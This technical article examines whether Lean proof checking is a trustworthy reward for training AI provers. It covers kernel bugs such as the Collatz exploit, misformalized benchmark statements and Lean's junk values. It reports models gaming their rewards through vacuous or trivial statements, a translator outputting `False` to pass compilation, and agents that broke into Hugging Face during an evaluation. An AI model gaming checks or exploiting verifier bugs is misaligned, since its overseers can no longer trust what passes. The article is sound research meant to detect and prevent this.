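An attacker who knows a bug in each of two kernels usually can't combine them to get a bad proof past both. A proof that exploits a bug in the first kernel contains an expression that the second one rejects, and adding an exploit for the second kernel does not remove that expression. Two kernels that each miss one bad proof in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million if their errors were random and unrelated, but this estimate does not apply here because neither an attacker nor a training process that reinforces whatever passes produces proofs at random.

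The Collatz proof got around this obstacle because Lean's kernel did not check one position at all. The kernel would accept any expression there, so an attacker could choose one that nanoda also wrongly accepted. If Lean's kernel had checked the position and wrongly accepted only one specific kind of expression, the attacker would have needed a nanoda bug involving the same kind.

Paulson doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, writing that no independent checker, to Paulson's knowledge, has ever caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Paulson compares the memory needed to store complete proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further bugs from the OpenAI search. That weakens Paulson's point, though these bugs came from a deliberate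 search and no one had used them to pass off a false theorem. In an exchange with Paulson, Isabelle's maintainer, Makarius, also wishes for an independently written checker for the logic that Isabelle shares with the HOL systems.

Two kernels are more likely to fail together if they have something in common, such as copied code. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, had the same Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official C++ code. Carneiro is also working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the bug.

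Kernels can also share a compiler or an export tool, and their developers can misunderstand Lean's rules in the same way. If the rules were inconsistent, every kernel that implemented them correctly would accept a proof of `False`. Rute (2025) had asked for a written specification of the strict checker so that others could build their own versions without copying the original.

Lean's developers have responded by encouraging more kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that hosts and tests independent kernels, now includes the Collatz exploit among its tests. Lean (2026), a presentation from June, named four kernels and invited anyone to submit another. By December, Breitner had counted 36. More kernels add protection only to the extent that their authors make different mistakes, so the ports among them help less than their number suggests.

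de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a new command, `lake check`, that exports a project and checks it again in a sandbox. Its strictest mode adds four other kernels, among them nanoda, lean4lean and the formally verified con-leche. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where an ordinary one might return a wrong verdict. De Moura warns that external checking does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines of Lean, though training problems are much smaller.

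### Would a trained model find such a bug unasked?

Breitner reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without explicit instructions to do so, and says the apparent exceptions were publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard describes two common reactions to AI-written Lean proofs. Some people treat any theorem with Lean code as certainly correct, while others conclude from the soundness bug and AI systems' habit of exploiting their rewards that passing Lean's check means little. Buzzard thinks the truth is more subtle than either view.

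A model can learn to exploit a bug without looking for one. DeepSeek's small prover probably learned its `apply?` trick because accidental successes earned reward. The Collatz bug is much harder to find by accident. A model would have to write a metaprogram that sends a specific kind of malformed type to the kernel and then derive `False` from it, which a prover that samples ordinary proofs would almost never do. An agent that can read Lean's source code and run experiments for hours is more likely to find it. Hulin and Selsam showed that AI can help find kernel bugs when people direct it to, so the main uncertainty is whether training would lead a model to do this by itself.

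In September 2026, two specialists in formal verification publicly bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find after experienced Lean programmers start examining the proof. The flaw can be an exploit of Lean or a subtle error in the theorem's statement.

The bettor on the "yes" side argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train on proofs and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. The bettor also draws on experience in computer security, where attackers keep finding routes that nobody had considered. Rowhammer, for example, corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells, so even a correct program can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.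 For the bettor, this removed any doubt that agents would misbehave under pressure from their training.

The same bettor wonders whether cheating during training first exposed some of the kernel bugs that OpenAI reported. De Moura describes Selsam assisting Lean FRO with a specialized security model, which suggests a deliberate search.

The other bettor, who writes metaprograms for Lean, agrees that more soundness bugs will appear and that some models will exploit them, but doubts that the exploits would stay hidden from experts for two days. An attack on the kernel has to pass through Comparator's exported text, which people can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine without running the attacker's code. They can also inspect the proof in ways the attacker did not plan for. For example, the elaborator immediately rejects the malformed type from the Collatz proof when someone writes it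 back out as ordinary source code. Suspicious metaprograms also tend to use a few recognizable functions, which a text search can find.

This argument is strongest for short proofs. The second bettor concedes that an exploit hidden in a very large development would be much harder to find, and language models can now write tens of millions of lines. Errors in the trusted statement are another weak point, and the bettor admits analyzing them only lightly.

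The bet does not settle how safe Lean is as a source of rewards. It could resolve "yes" because of a wrong theorem statement, without any attack on Lean. A "no" would show that experts can quickly expose a false proof of a famous theorem. During training, however, no expert reads the thousands of proofs in each round, and the model's parameters change long before two days have passed.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping the exported text of every rewarded proof and rechecking it whenever a kernel fix comes out. In the Collatz case, rechecking with the corrected kernel would have rejected the proof three days after its publication. It would also show a training team which update first rewarded a false proof.

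## miniF2F and machine-translated training sets: theorem statements that say the wrong thing

Even a corrected kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A formal statement is misformalized if it means something different from the problem it is supposed to express. Misformalized statements are common in the benchmarks used to test provers and in the machine-translated datasets used to train them.

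### How a statement goes wrong

An extra assumption or a weaker conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove, while a missing assumption or a stronger conclusion makes it harder to prove and can make it false. If an extra assumption contradicts the others, the statement is vacuous, and a prover can derive any conclusion from the assumptions.

The examples below come from three sources. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five Lean benchmarks. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepSeek's first Lean prover and its training data. Rute (2025) started the forum thread *ProverBench*, about a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its V2 prover.

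| Error | Intended meaning | Lean statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing assumption | Joining 997 points in pairs gives at least 1,991 midpoints | The points may coincide | False: 997 copies of one point have a single midpoint |
| Contradictory assumptions | N is the smallest period of an infinite word | No number below N is a period, not even 0 | Vacuous: shifting a word by 0 places never changes it |
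| Wrong quantifier | A determinant with entries a, b and c equals D | It equals D for all nonzero a, b and c | Vacuous: the determinant changes with a, b and c |
| Wrong domain | For positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ | The same, but for n = 0 as well | Vacuous: Mathlib lists no divisors of 0, so n = 0 gives 0 = 1 |
| Weaker claim | Prove an inequality and find when equality holds | Prove the inequality | True, but easier |
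| False claim | 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ | 4kxy − 1 never divides z, for any z | False: every number divides itself |

In the last example, the writer used z without declaring it, and Lean silently added it as a new variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off the setting that allows this, so that Lean reports an error instead.

A prover can earn reward for a vacuous statement without doing any real mathematics. The proof passes the kernel, the axiom listing and even Comparator, because it is a valid proof of the given statement. If the statement is weaker than the intended theorem, the prover earns full reward for part of the work. A false statement has no valid proof, so honest work on it earns no reward unless the prover also learns from refutations, as AlphaProof did.

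Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions usually make a problem easier. This is true when part of the question is omitted, but omitting an assumption makes a theorem more general. In one of their examples, the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise doesn't require a space to be finite-dimensional. They consider this condition essential, but the theorem is true without it because every subspace of a vector space has a complement.

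Corrections to faulty statements can also be wrong. Xin and colleagues propose a corrected version of the determinant problem in which D² = 154 for any nonzero a, b and c. But when all three equal 1, the determinant of their matrix is 13 and its square is 169, which makes the corrected statement false. The English problem was already faulty, so an accurate translation would not have fixed it.

### The versions of miniF2F

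miniF2F, the benchmark behind many of the scores in earlier sections, has 488 problems, divided equally between a validation set and a test set. Its first Lean version used Lean 3. Several groups then produced Lean 4 versions and corrected different statements in each, and papers often don't specify which one they used. The company Harmonic published a cleaned-up version, but according to Rute, other researchers avoided it because Harmonic had also changed which problems belonged to the test set.

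One error escaped the notice of both the DeepSeek and the Kimina teams. The problem mathd_algebra_275 gives (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 and asks for (⁴√11)^(6x+2). Since 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8, the answer is (1/5)² × 11² = 121/25. The Lean version, with a one-line proof, was:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
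  norm_num at h
```

Lean treats the exponent `1 / 4` as natural-number division, which rounds down to 0. The base is therefore 11⁰ = 1, and every power of it is 1, so the assumption `h` reduces to 1 = 1/5. The tactic `norm_num`, which simplifies numerical expressions, completes the proof from this contradiction.

In Rute's thread, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved the problem with `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with `False`, leaving the prover only to find a contradiction. Kimina's prover did not find the contradiction or solve the problem. Zhu suggested that reinforcement learning may have taught DeepSeek's model to recognize such errors. A single proof is weak evidence for this, because a prover that routinely simplifies its assumptions would find the contradiction by accident. However, the use of `exfalso` suggests that the model had detected it.

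### How many statements are wrong, and what corrections do to scores

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared every miniF2F statement with its English problem. They found 16 that were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test set. Another 169 were easier than the original problem, 81 of them excessively so. In all, they corrected more than 300 Lean statements.

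Other audits give lower numbers because they count different things. In *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), experts judged 16.4 percent of the statements, or about 80, to be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also wrote a program that reports a defect as certain only if it can prove the defect exists, for example with a counterexample. It reported 13 certain defects in a Lean 4 version from 2023, six in a later version of the same files and none in Harmonic's version.

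The program also certified eight defects, including three counterexamples, in each of the two corrected versions that Ospanov and colleagues released. They say they supply a formal proof of every theorem. No statement can have both a proof and a counterexample, so either the two groups examined different files or one of them is mistaken.

In the first corrected version, v2s, the Lean and English statements match, and both include the answer. The second, v2c, restores the form of the original competition, so the prover often has to find the answer or choose it from a list. These are the percentages of test problems that provers solved within 32 attempts:

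| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill, 7 billion parameters | 65.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |

The small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved about 13 fewer problems on v2s than on the original miniF2F. It gained five whose original statements were unprovable and lost 17 whose original statements were too easy. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved about 19 fewer, but the same two groups of problems account for a net loss of only two. The rest must come from other problems, perhaps because of smaller changes in wording or chance.

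False statements in a benchmark lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems from four benchmarks, all with certified defects that made them unprovable, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek's small V2 prover then solved three and a Kimina prover solved two; neither had solved any before. Easy statements raise scores, so a plausible total can hide many errors of both kinds.

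The distortion is larger when a model also translates the problem. Ospanov and colleagues gave the English problems to Kimina's translator and passed the results to Goedel-Prover-V2. On the original test set, the pair proved 77.5 percent of the problems. When the researchers stopped counting proofs of oversimplified statements, the figure fell to 49.2 percent. On v2s, it fell from 74.2 to 69.7 percent.

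ProverBench, the benchmark in Rute's thread, has a different defect in that about a third of its 325 problems contain an `axiom`. One axiom states that T(1, 0) = 3 for every linear function T, which is false for the zero function. `False` can be proved from this axiom in one line, and Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" such problems this way.

### ProofGate's audit of released proofs

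*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) separates three faults that can inflate a prover's score: unfaithful proofs, statements that do not match the problem, and vacuous problems. Its software lists each proof's axioms, scans for banned tactics, searches for counterexamples and scores how well the Lean statement matches the English one.

They examined 635 released proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina's 72-billion-parameter prover. None contained `sorry`. Except for the 11 Kimina proofs with `native_decide` mentioned earlier, all used only the standard axioms.

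These results concern the proofs, and a proof from contradictory assumptions passes the same test. But the alignment score flagged 15.2 percent of DeepSeek's test problems as mismatched. Yang and colleagues note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of the expert figure in *ReForm*.

Similar totals do not show that the software and the experts flagged the same statements. The score also relies on SBERT, a model that measures how similar two texts are overall, so it would probably change little if a fourth root became a zeroth power. Yang and colleagues give no rate for vacuous problems in the three findings they highlight.

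Their third finding is that Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F release contains no proofs to audit. The files contain the benchmark's own statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

### Error rates in training sets

People can check a few hundred benchmark statements by hand, but not the hundreds of thousands in a training set. Most training statements come from autoformalization, or machine translation into formal language, and the translations are often wrong. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) provides labels for 3,752 machine translations, and only 1,142 of them (30 percent) match the original problem. DeepSeek trained its first prover on 712,073 statements that had passed two filters, but Xin and colleagues estimated that at least 20 percent were still incorrect.

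A later set, FineLeanCorpus, has about 286,000 statements, each of which passed checks by Lean and by a model trained to judge translations. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports human checks of samples from 11 of the set's sources, with accuracy ranging from 69 to 100 percent. The largest source, a collection of competition problems that supplies 70 percent of the set, was 73 percent accurate. Weighting each source by its size gives about 77 percent overall. If the samples are representative, about 65,000 of the statements are wrong.

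Human-written statements also contain errors, so they are not a safe standard of comparison. Experts working with Chen and colleagues found errors in 38.5 percent of the human-written statements in ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises. *Ground False* reports that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements were false and another 100 were unfaithful in some other way, for a total of 56 percent. In six other benchmarks, the rate ranged from 4.8 to 60 percent.

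Expert labels can be wrong too. *Fyan* (2026) compares two model judges on 300 of the pairs that the *ReForm* experts had labeled. The judges disagreed on 67 pairs. By the original labels, the simpler judge was right on 45 and Fyan's more elaborate judge on 22. After a second check of the labels, the counts were 24 and 43. The check must have changed at least 21 labels, and it reversed the judges' ranking.

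### What the filters catch

Compilation is the easiest check to run, but it catches mainly syntax and type errors. In one comparison in *ReForm*, a translator produced Lean code that compiled for 73 percent of Putnam problems, but a model judge rated only 17 percent faithful.

Two other filters use a prover. The first tries to disprove the statement, as AlphaProof did. The second keeps the assumptions, replaces the conclusion with `False` and tries to prove the result. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory and the original statement is vacuous. Xin and colleagues used the second test on a statement that assumed z² = −1 for every complex number z, and the prover derived a contradiction in one line by setting z to 1.

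If either test succeeds, the result is certain because Lean checks the proof. The statement may still be wrong if both tests fail, since the prover may not have found the counterexample or contradiction. Neither test can detect a true statement that is easier than the intended one.

Finding those errors requires comparing the Lean statement with the English problem. One method has a model translate the Lean statement back into English, and a second model compares the result with the original. Other judges read the Lean code directly. The table shows how well some of these filters agreed with human labels.

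| Filter | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 50 competition problems | 54% of final statements correct, compared with 38% for a single unfiltered translation |
| Compilation and CriticLean's judge | The same 50 problems | 84% correct |
| Translation back into English | Output of the Herald translator on miniF2F | Filter approved 97.5%, people 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 250 correct and 250 incorrect pairs | Approved 95.6% of correct and 17.2% of incorrect pairs |
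| CriticLean's most accurate judge | The same 500 pairs | Approved 88.4% of correct and 14.4% of incorrect pairs |
| GPT-4o as judge | The same 500 pairs | Approved 95.6% of correct and 60.0% of incorrect pairs |
| GPT-5.2, asked about six types of error | 92 problems | Found 91% of errors, but 76% of its alarms were false |

The Herald comparison overstates the filter's leniency because the translator had 128 attempts at each problem, while the human experts judged only the first translation that compiled. When the translator had a single attempt, the filter approved fewer translations than the experts did, 49.6 percent compared with 55.3 percent.

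Repeated attempts are still risky, because a judge with an independent 5 percent chance of approving each faulty translation would almost certainly approve at least one of 128. In practice, the errors are less independent. CriticLean's pipeline approved a translation for only 52.8 percent of 500 problems, even with up to 200 attempts per problem, which suggests that the judge repeatedly rejects faulty translations of some problems.

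Even with newer models, people still need to check formalizations. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that matches research papers with their Lean versions and was tested on 98 items from three projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated some partial formalizations as more complete than they were, and GPT-6 Sol rated some faithful ones as partial. The paper advises having a person confirm an item before relying on it.

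AlphaProof's developers accepted a new translation if their prover could show it equivalent to a trusted Lean version, but wrong translations of easy problems can pass this test. To address this, *SemantEq* (2026) also requires a proof that one statement implies the other to use the first statement in every branch of the argument. Two unrelated theorems would fail, since the second can be proved without the first. The method can measure a translator's accuracy, but it cannot filter new problems that have no trusted version.

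Some researchers also use these filters as rewards for training the translator, which then learns to exploit whatever the filters miss. *FormaRL* (2025) combines a syntax check by Lean with a consistency check by a language model. With only the syntax check, the translator learned to state every theorem as `False`, which always compiles but doesn't match the problem. With only the consistency check, it copied the English problem into its answer.

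Training a translator with reinforcement learning can work when the reward depends on a statement's meaning as well as whether it compiles. Chen and colleagues rewarded a translator only if its statement compiled and a CriticLean judge approved it. Human reviewers then found 86.1 percent of its miniF2F translations and 69.4 percent of its ProofNet translations correct.

### Why vacuous statements earn more than their share of rewards

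Vacuous statements can make up a small share of a training set and still produce a much larger share of the rewards, because they are easier to prove than the rest. Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 training statements are vacuous, and that the prover solves 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. It then proves 450 of the 500 vacuous statements and 1,900 of the other 9,500, so about 19 percent of its 2,350 successes come from vacuous statements.

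The share depends heavily on how hard the other statements are:

| Solve rate on the other statements | Vacuous statements proved | Others proved | Vacuous share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 20% | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 60% | 450 | 5,700 | 7% |

The problem is therefore worst for a weak prover or a very hard training set. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the true rate is hard to measure. The program by Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified 141 defects among FormalMATH's 5,560 problems. Of these, 55 were counterexamples, so at most 86 were vacuous statements, or about 1.5 percent of the set. The program misses any contradiction it cannot prove.

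These figures describe expert iteration, which trains on one accepted proof per statement. GRPO gives less weight to easy statements. By the formula in the first section, the advantages of a group's accepted proofs add up to the group size times √(q(1−q)), where q is the success rate. This is 0.3 per sampled proof at a success rate of 90 percent and 0.4 at 20 percent. If the prover succeeds 90 percent of the time on every vacuous statement and 20 percent on every other, the vacuous ones supply 150 of the 3,950 units of weight, or about 4 percent. A vacuous statement whose contradiction the prover finds half the time gets the largest weight, 0.5.

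Some training pipelines remove easy statements. *Seed-Prover* (2025), ByteDance's predecessor to Seed-Prover 1.5, leaves out problems that the prover solves in more than a quarter of its attempts. This would remove every vacuous statement in the example. Such a rule keeps only the vacuous statements whose contradictions are well hidden, so training on them would reward the prover for searching carefully for flaws.

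Developers can also filter the proofs. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes Harmonic's prover, reports training only on proofs that pass a nontriviality test. If the data includes a proof in ordinary language, a judge also predicts whether the formal proof is faithful to it. Developers can also rerun each accepted proof with the conclusion replaced by `False`. The one-line proof of mathd_algebra_275 would still pass, which shows that the theorem's assumptions are contradictory. This test is more precise than banning `exfalso`, which valid proofs use to dismiss impossible cases.

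No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of wrong statements on what a prover learns. Xin and colleagues come closest. They trained two copies of the same base model on equal amounts of proof data, one from statements that a model had rated highly and the other from statements it had rated poorly. With 128 attempts per problem, the copy trained on highly rated statements solved 42.6 percent of the miniF2F test and the other solved 38.1 percent. But the ratings measured how interesting and complex a statement was, not whether it matched the English problem, so the difference may only show that harder statements make better training data.

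A direct experiment would train two copies of a prover on the same problem set, with the vacuous statements removed for one copy. The original miniF2F would be a poor test because searching for contradictions raises the score there, whereas on a corrected benchmark it would only use up attempts.

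## Division by zero in Mathlib: conventions that make unintended proofs easy

A Lean statement can match its English original symbol for symbol and still mean something else, because Lean gives values to expressions that mathematics leaves undefined. For example, 1/0 equals 0 in Lean. Lean users call these arbitrary defaults junk values. They don't make false formal statements provable, but they can turn a hard or impossible problem into one with a one-line proof.

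### Why Lean gives 1/0 a value

In Lean's logic, a function from real numbers to real numbers must return a real number for every input. Many programming languages stop with an error when a program divides by zero (Inoue, 2025, *Lean does not panic when division by zero*). A mathematical function can't do this, so whoever defines division must either choose a value for 1/0 or change the function's type so that it accepts only nonzero denominators.

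Earlier versions of Lean took the second route and required a proof that the denominator was not zero, according to *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025). In a forum thread started by Boldt (2025), *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, Jireh Loreaux suggests writing 1/(2/3 + 4/5) this way to see the drawback. The expression needs three proofs, one each for 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5. If a user later replaces a denominator y with an equal expression z, the attached proof still refers to y, and Lean rejects the result until the user replaces the proof too.

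A default value avoids this, and it lets many laws hold without exceptions. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, gives the example (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, where both sides are 0 when z is 0. The law x/x = 1 still requires x to be nonzero. A Rocq user gives a similar reason in a reply to Tiwari's *Division and Mod by 0*, explaining that automation works better with lemmas that apply to all values.

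Lean users often link to Kevin Buzzard's 2020 FAQ on division by zero in type theory, which stresses that the particular value doesn't matter as long as there is one. In a later discussion, started by Voss (2025), *Documenting lean pitfalls*, Buzzard said this was not entirely accurate, because some junk values are better than others. For example, 0 is the only constant value of x/0 for which the law above holds at z = 0. If x/0 were 37 for every x, the left side would be 37 and the right side 74.

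The usual argument that 1/0 = 0 leads to a contradiction multiplies both sides by 0 to get 1 = 0. That step uses the rule (a/b) · b = a, which Mathlib proves only for nonzero b, so the argument fails. Paulson describes the definition as conservative: Lean's division agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division is defined, and theorems that don't mention division mean what they did before. The risk is that someone reads a theorem about Lean's division as a theorem about ordinary division.

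### The main conventions

| Expression | Value in Mathlib | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x / 0 | 0 | 1/0 = 0 |
| a − b for natural numbers with a < b | 0 | 2 − 3 = 0 |
| Square root of a negative real number | 0 | √(−4) = 0 |
| Logarithm of a negative real number | log of its absolute value | log(−e) = 1 |
| Logarithm of 0 | 0 | log 0 = 0 |
| Derivative where none exists | 0 | \|x\| has derivative 0 at 0 |
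| Integral of a non-integrable function | 0 | The integral of 1 over the whole real line is 0 |
| Infinite sum of reals that does not converge absolutely | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 + … = 0 |
| Supremum of a set of reals that is empty or has no upper bound | 0 | The supremum of all reals is 0 |
| Size of an infinite set, as a natural number | 0 | The set of primes has size 0 |

The convention in the infinite sums row also applies to some convergent series. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the logarithm of 2, but reordering its terms can change the sum. Mathlib's standard infinite sum requires the same result in every order, so its value for this series is 0.

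The convention for logarithms is easy to get wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues incorrectly list the logarithm of every negative number as 0, as does the catalogue of junk values that *Seed-Prover 1.5* supplies to a model that reviews statements. A reviewer who relied on either list would accept the claim that log x = 1 only for x = e, which is false in Lean because log(−e) is also 1.

Junk values can also enter through notation. In Voss's thread, Floris van Doorn proves in Lean that the supremum of all real x below −3 is 0, when it should be −3. The notation he uses contains two suprema. For each real x, the inner one ranges over proofs that x < −3. If x is −3 or more, no such proof exists, so the inner supremum is taken over an empty set and equals 0. The outer supremum then includes this 0 in the values it ranges over.

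### Three statements and their repairs

The first statement claims that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts this proof:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The proof supplies x = 0 and cites Mathlib's theorem that anything divided by 0 is 0. The repaired statement requires x to be nonzero. It is false, and Lean accepts a proof of its negation:

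```
example : ¬ ∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0 := by
  rintro ⟨x, hx, h⟩
  exact one_div_ne_zero hx h
```

The second statement says that the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, adds up to 0:

```
example : (∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℝ)) = 0 :=
  tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable Real.not_summable_one_div_natCast
```

The sum starts at n = 0, but that term is 1/0 = 0 and changes nothing. The proof cites the fact that the series diverges, which is exactly why a mathematician would reject the statement. `HasSum` repairs it by asserting both that a series converges and what it converges to:

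```
example : ¬ HasSum (fun n : ℕ => 1 / (n : ℝ)) 0 :=
  fun h => Real.not_summable_one_div_natCast h.summable
```

In both repairs, the prover has to establish the new condition. Adding it as an assumption would not help. The statement "there is an x such that, if x is nonzero, then 1/x = 0" is still true because x = 0 satisfies it, and "if the harmonic series converges, its sum is 0" is true because the series doesn't converge.

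The third statement, a − b + b = a, is a true law that becomes false for natural numbers. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3:

```
example : ¬ ∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a :=
  fun h => absurd (h 2 3) (by decide)
```

Here an assumption is the right repair, because the law should hold only when the subtraction makes sense. Using integers also works:

```
example (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a :=
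  Nat.sub_add_cancel h

example (a b : ℤ) : a - b + b = a := sub_add_cancel a b
```

Truncated subtraction can also let Lean prove equations that are false in ordinary arithmetic. The thread *junk values*, started by Srinivas (2023), quotes Oliver Nash's example 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0, which Lean proves by calculation alone. The true difference is 1728 − 1729 = −1.

### Recorded cases

The clearest case of a trained prover benefiting from such a convention is mathd_algebra_275, a miniF2F problem that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved because 1/4 rounds down to 0 in the natural numbers. Published examples of AI systems exploiting division by zero itself are harder to find, though at least one statement from a well-known problem collection allowed it.

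Erdős Problem 480 asks whether, given an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy |x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n). Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite an error in its Lean version that AI formalization work exposed. The statement required m, rather than n, to be nonzero. When n = 0, the left side is |xₘ − xₘ| = 0 and the right side is 1/0, which Mathlib defines as 0. The inequality therefore holds for every m, which gives infinitely many pairs without any of the intended mathematics.

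Other statements become impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a competition problem in which the task is to find all positive integers k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The answer is k = 2 and n = 4, since 49 − 81 = −32 divides 16 + 16 = 32. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where 49 − 81 is 0, so the formal statement is false with the correct answer because 0 does not divide 32.

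A junk value can also weaken a theorem without making it trivial. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a library whose Lean code was written by Claude models. According to one lemma, if a subspace V has larger dimension than a finite-dimensional subspace U, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to all of U. The first Lean version measured dimension with `Module.finrank`, which is 0 for infinite-dimensional spaces. When V was infinite-dimensional, the assumption dim U < dim V became dim U < 0, which is never true, so the lemma covered only finite-dimensional V. The repaired version measures dimension with cardinal numbers, which distinguish infinite sizes from 0.

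Some problems only become more tedious. In Rute's thread on benchmark errors, Deming Xu could not get DeepSeek's model to prove a miniF2F problem with nested fractions:

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53.

On paper, x cannot make a denominator zero, and the solution is x = 3/4. In Lean, a prover also has to exclude x = −3, x = −4 and x = −11/3, each of which makes one of the denominators 0. At these values the left side is 8/3, 3 or 2, so none is a solution, but a person solving the problem by hand would never check them.

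Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis could have had a similar problem. The Riemann zeta function has no value at 1, but its Lean definition divides by zero there and gives ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* lists this formula among surprising facts that Lean can verify. In Boldt's thread, James Hanson explains that if the value had been 0, some innocent-looking versions of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false just because 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line. Mathlib's statement explicitly excludes 1, although the nonzero value makes this unnecessary.

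*Formal Conjectures* (2026), Google DeepMind's collection of research problems stated in Lean, gives the best available indication of how common such errors are. Its maintainers had corrected 291 wrong statements, and they classified 103 of these (35 percent) as misunderstandings of how Lean represents types or operations. This class includes truncated subtraction but also mistakes such as forgetting that 0 is a natural number, so the share due to junk values is smaller.

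### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to state every condition that ordinary mathematics takes for granted. In Rute's thread, Joseph Myers describes his rule for formalizing Olympiad problems: the statement assumes that any denominator in the assumptions is nonzero, and requires the prover to show the same for any denominator in the conclusion. Myers allows exceptions where the condition is obvious. The extra conditions make statements longer, and those in the conclusion require additional proof.

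The inverse problems library goes further, with the goal of defining each new function only where it makes sense. It first defined one such function, a generalized inverse for operators, as 0 outside its natural domain, so every theorem that used the function had to assume that the input lay inside the domain. Redefining the function took several hours of agent computing time. The new approach makes proofs longer, but the library's developers consider this a minor drawback because AI writes the proofs.

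Replacing natural numbers with integers, rationals or reals avoids truncated subtraction. *Hilbert* (2025), a prover that breaks theorems into smaller goals, instructs its model to make this replacement in the goals it writes, unless the original theorem requires natural numbers. The conversion has to come before the subtraction, since converting the result of the natural-number subtraction 2 − 3 still gives 0. Integer division still rounds, and division by zero is still defined for reals. Reals are also a poor choice for number theory because every nonzero real number divides every other, so a divisibility statement would no longer express what was intended.

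Types matter even when a problem has no variables. *Formal Conjectures* discusses a question that asks for the value of 1/2 · 2 and leaves the answer for the solver to fill in. Lean accepts the rational number 1, but it also accepts the natural number 0, because it then interprets the whole equation in the natural numbers, where 1/2 is 0. Declaring in advance that the answer is rational removes the ambiguity.

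Linters, programs that scan code for suspicious patterns, need little enough compute to run on an entire dataset. The linter by Ammanamanchi and colleagues looks for operations such as division and tries to prove that each is safe. If a statement assumes 0 < b, for example, the linter can prove that b is nonzero and gives no warning. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total, it gave 1,518 warnings about possible division by zero, 796 about natural-number subtraction and 540 about functions such as square roots and logarithms. Many problems appear in more than one version, so these totals count some defects repeatedly.

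A warning means the linter could not prove the operation safe, which doesn't make the statement wrong. For example, the nested-fraction problem has no conditions on its denominators but is still true. The linter also misses conditions that are part of a variable's type, such as a type that contains only positive numbers. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 warnings by hand, 42 were about operations that had no safeguard.

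They also had language models judge these warnings. The best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right 83 percent of the time, a modest improvement over the 76 percent from accepting every warning. It cost 9 cents for the whole set.

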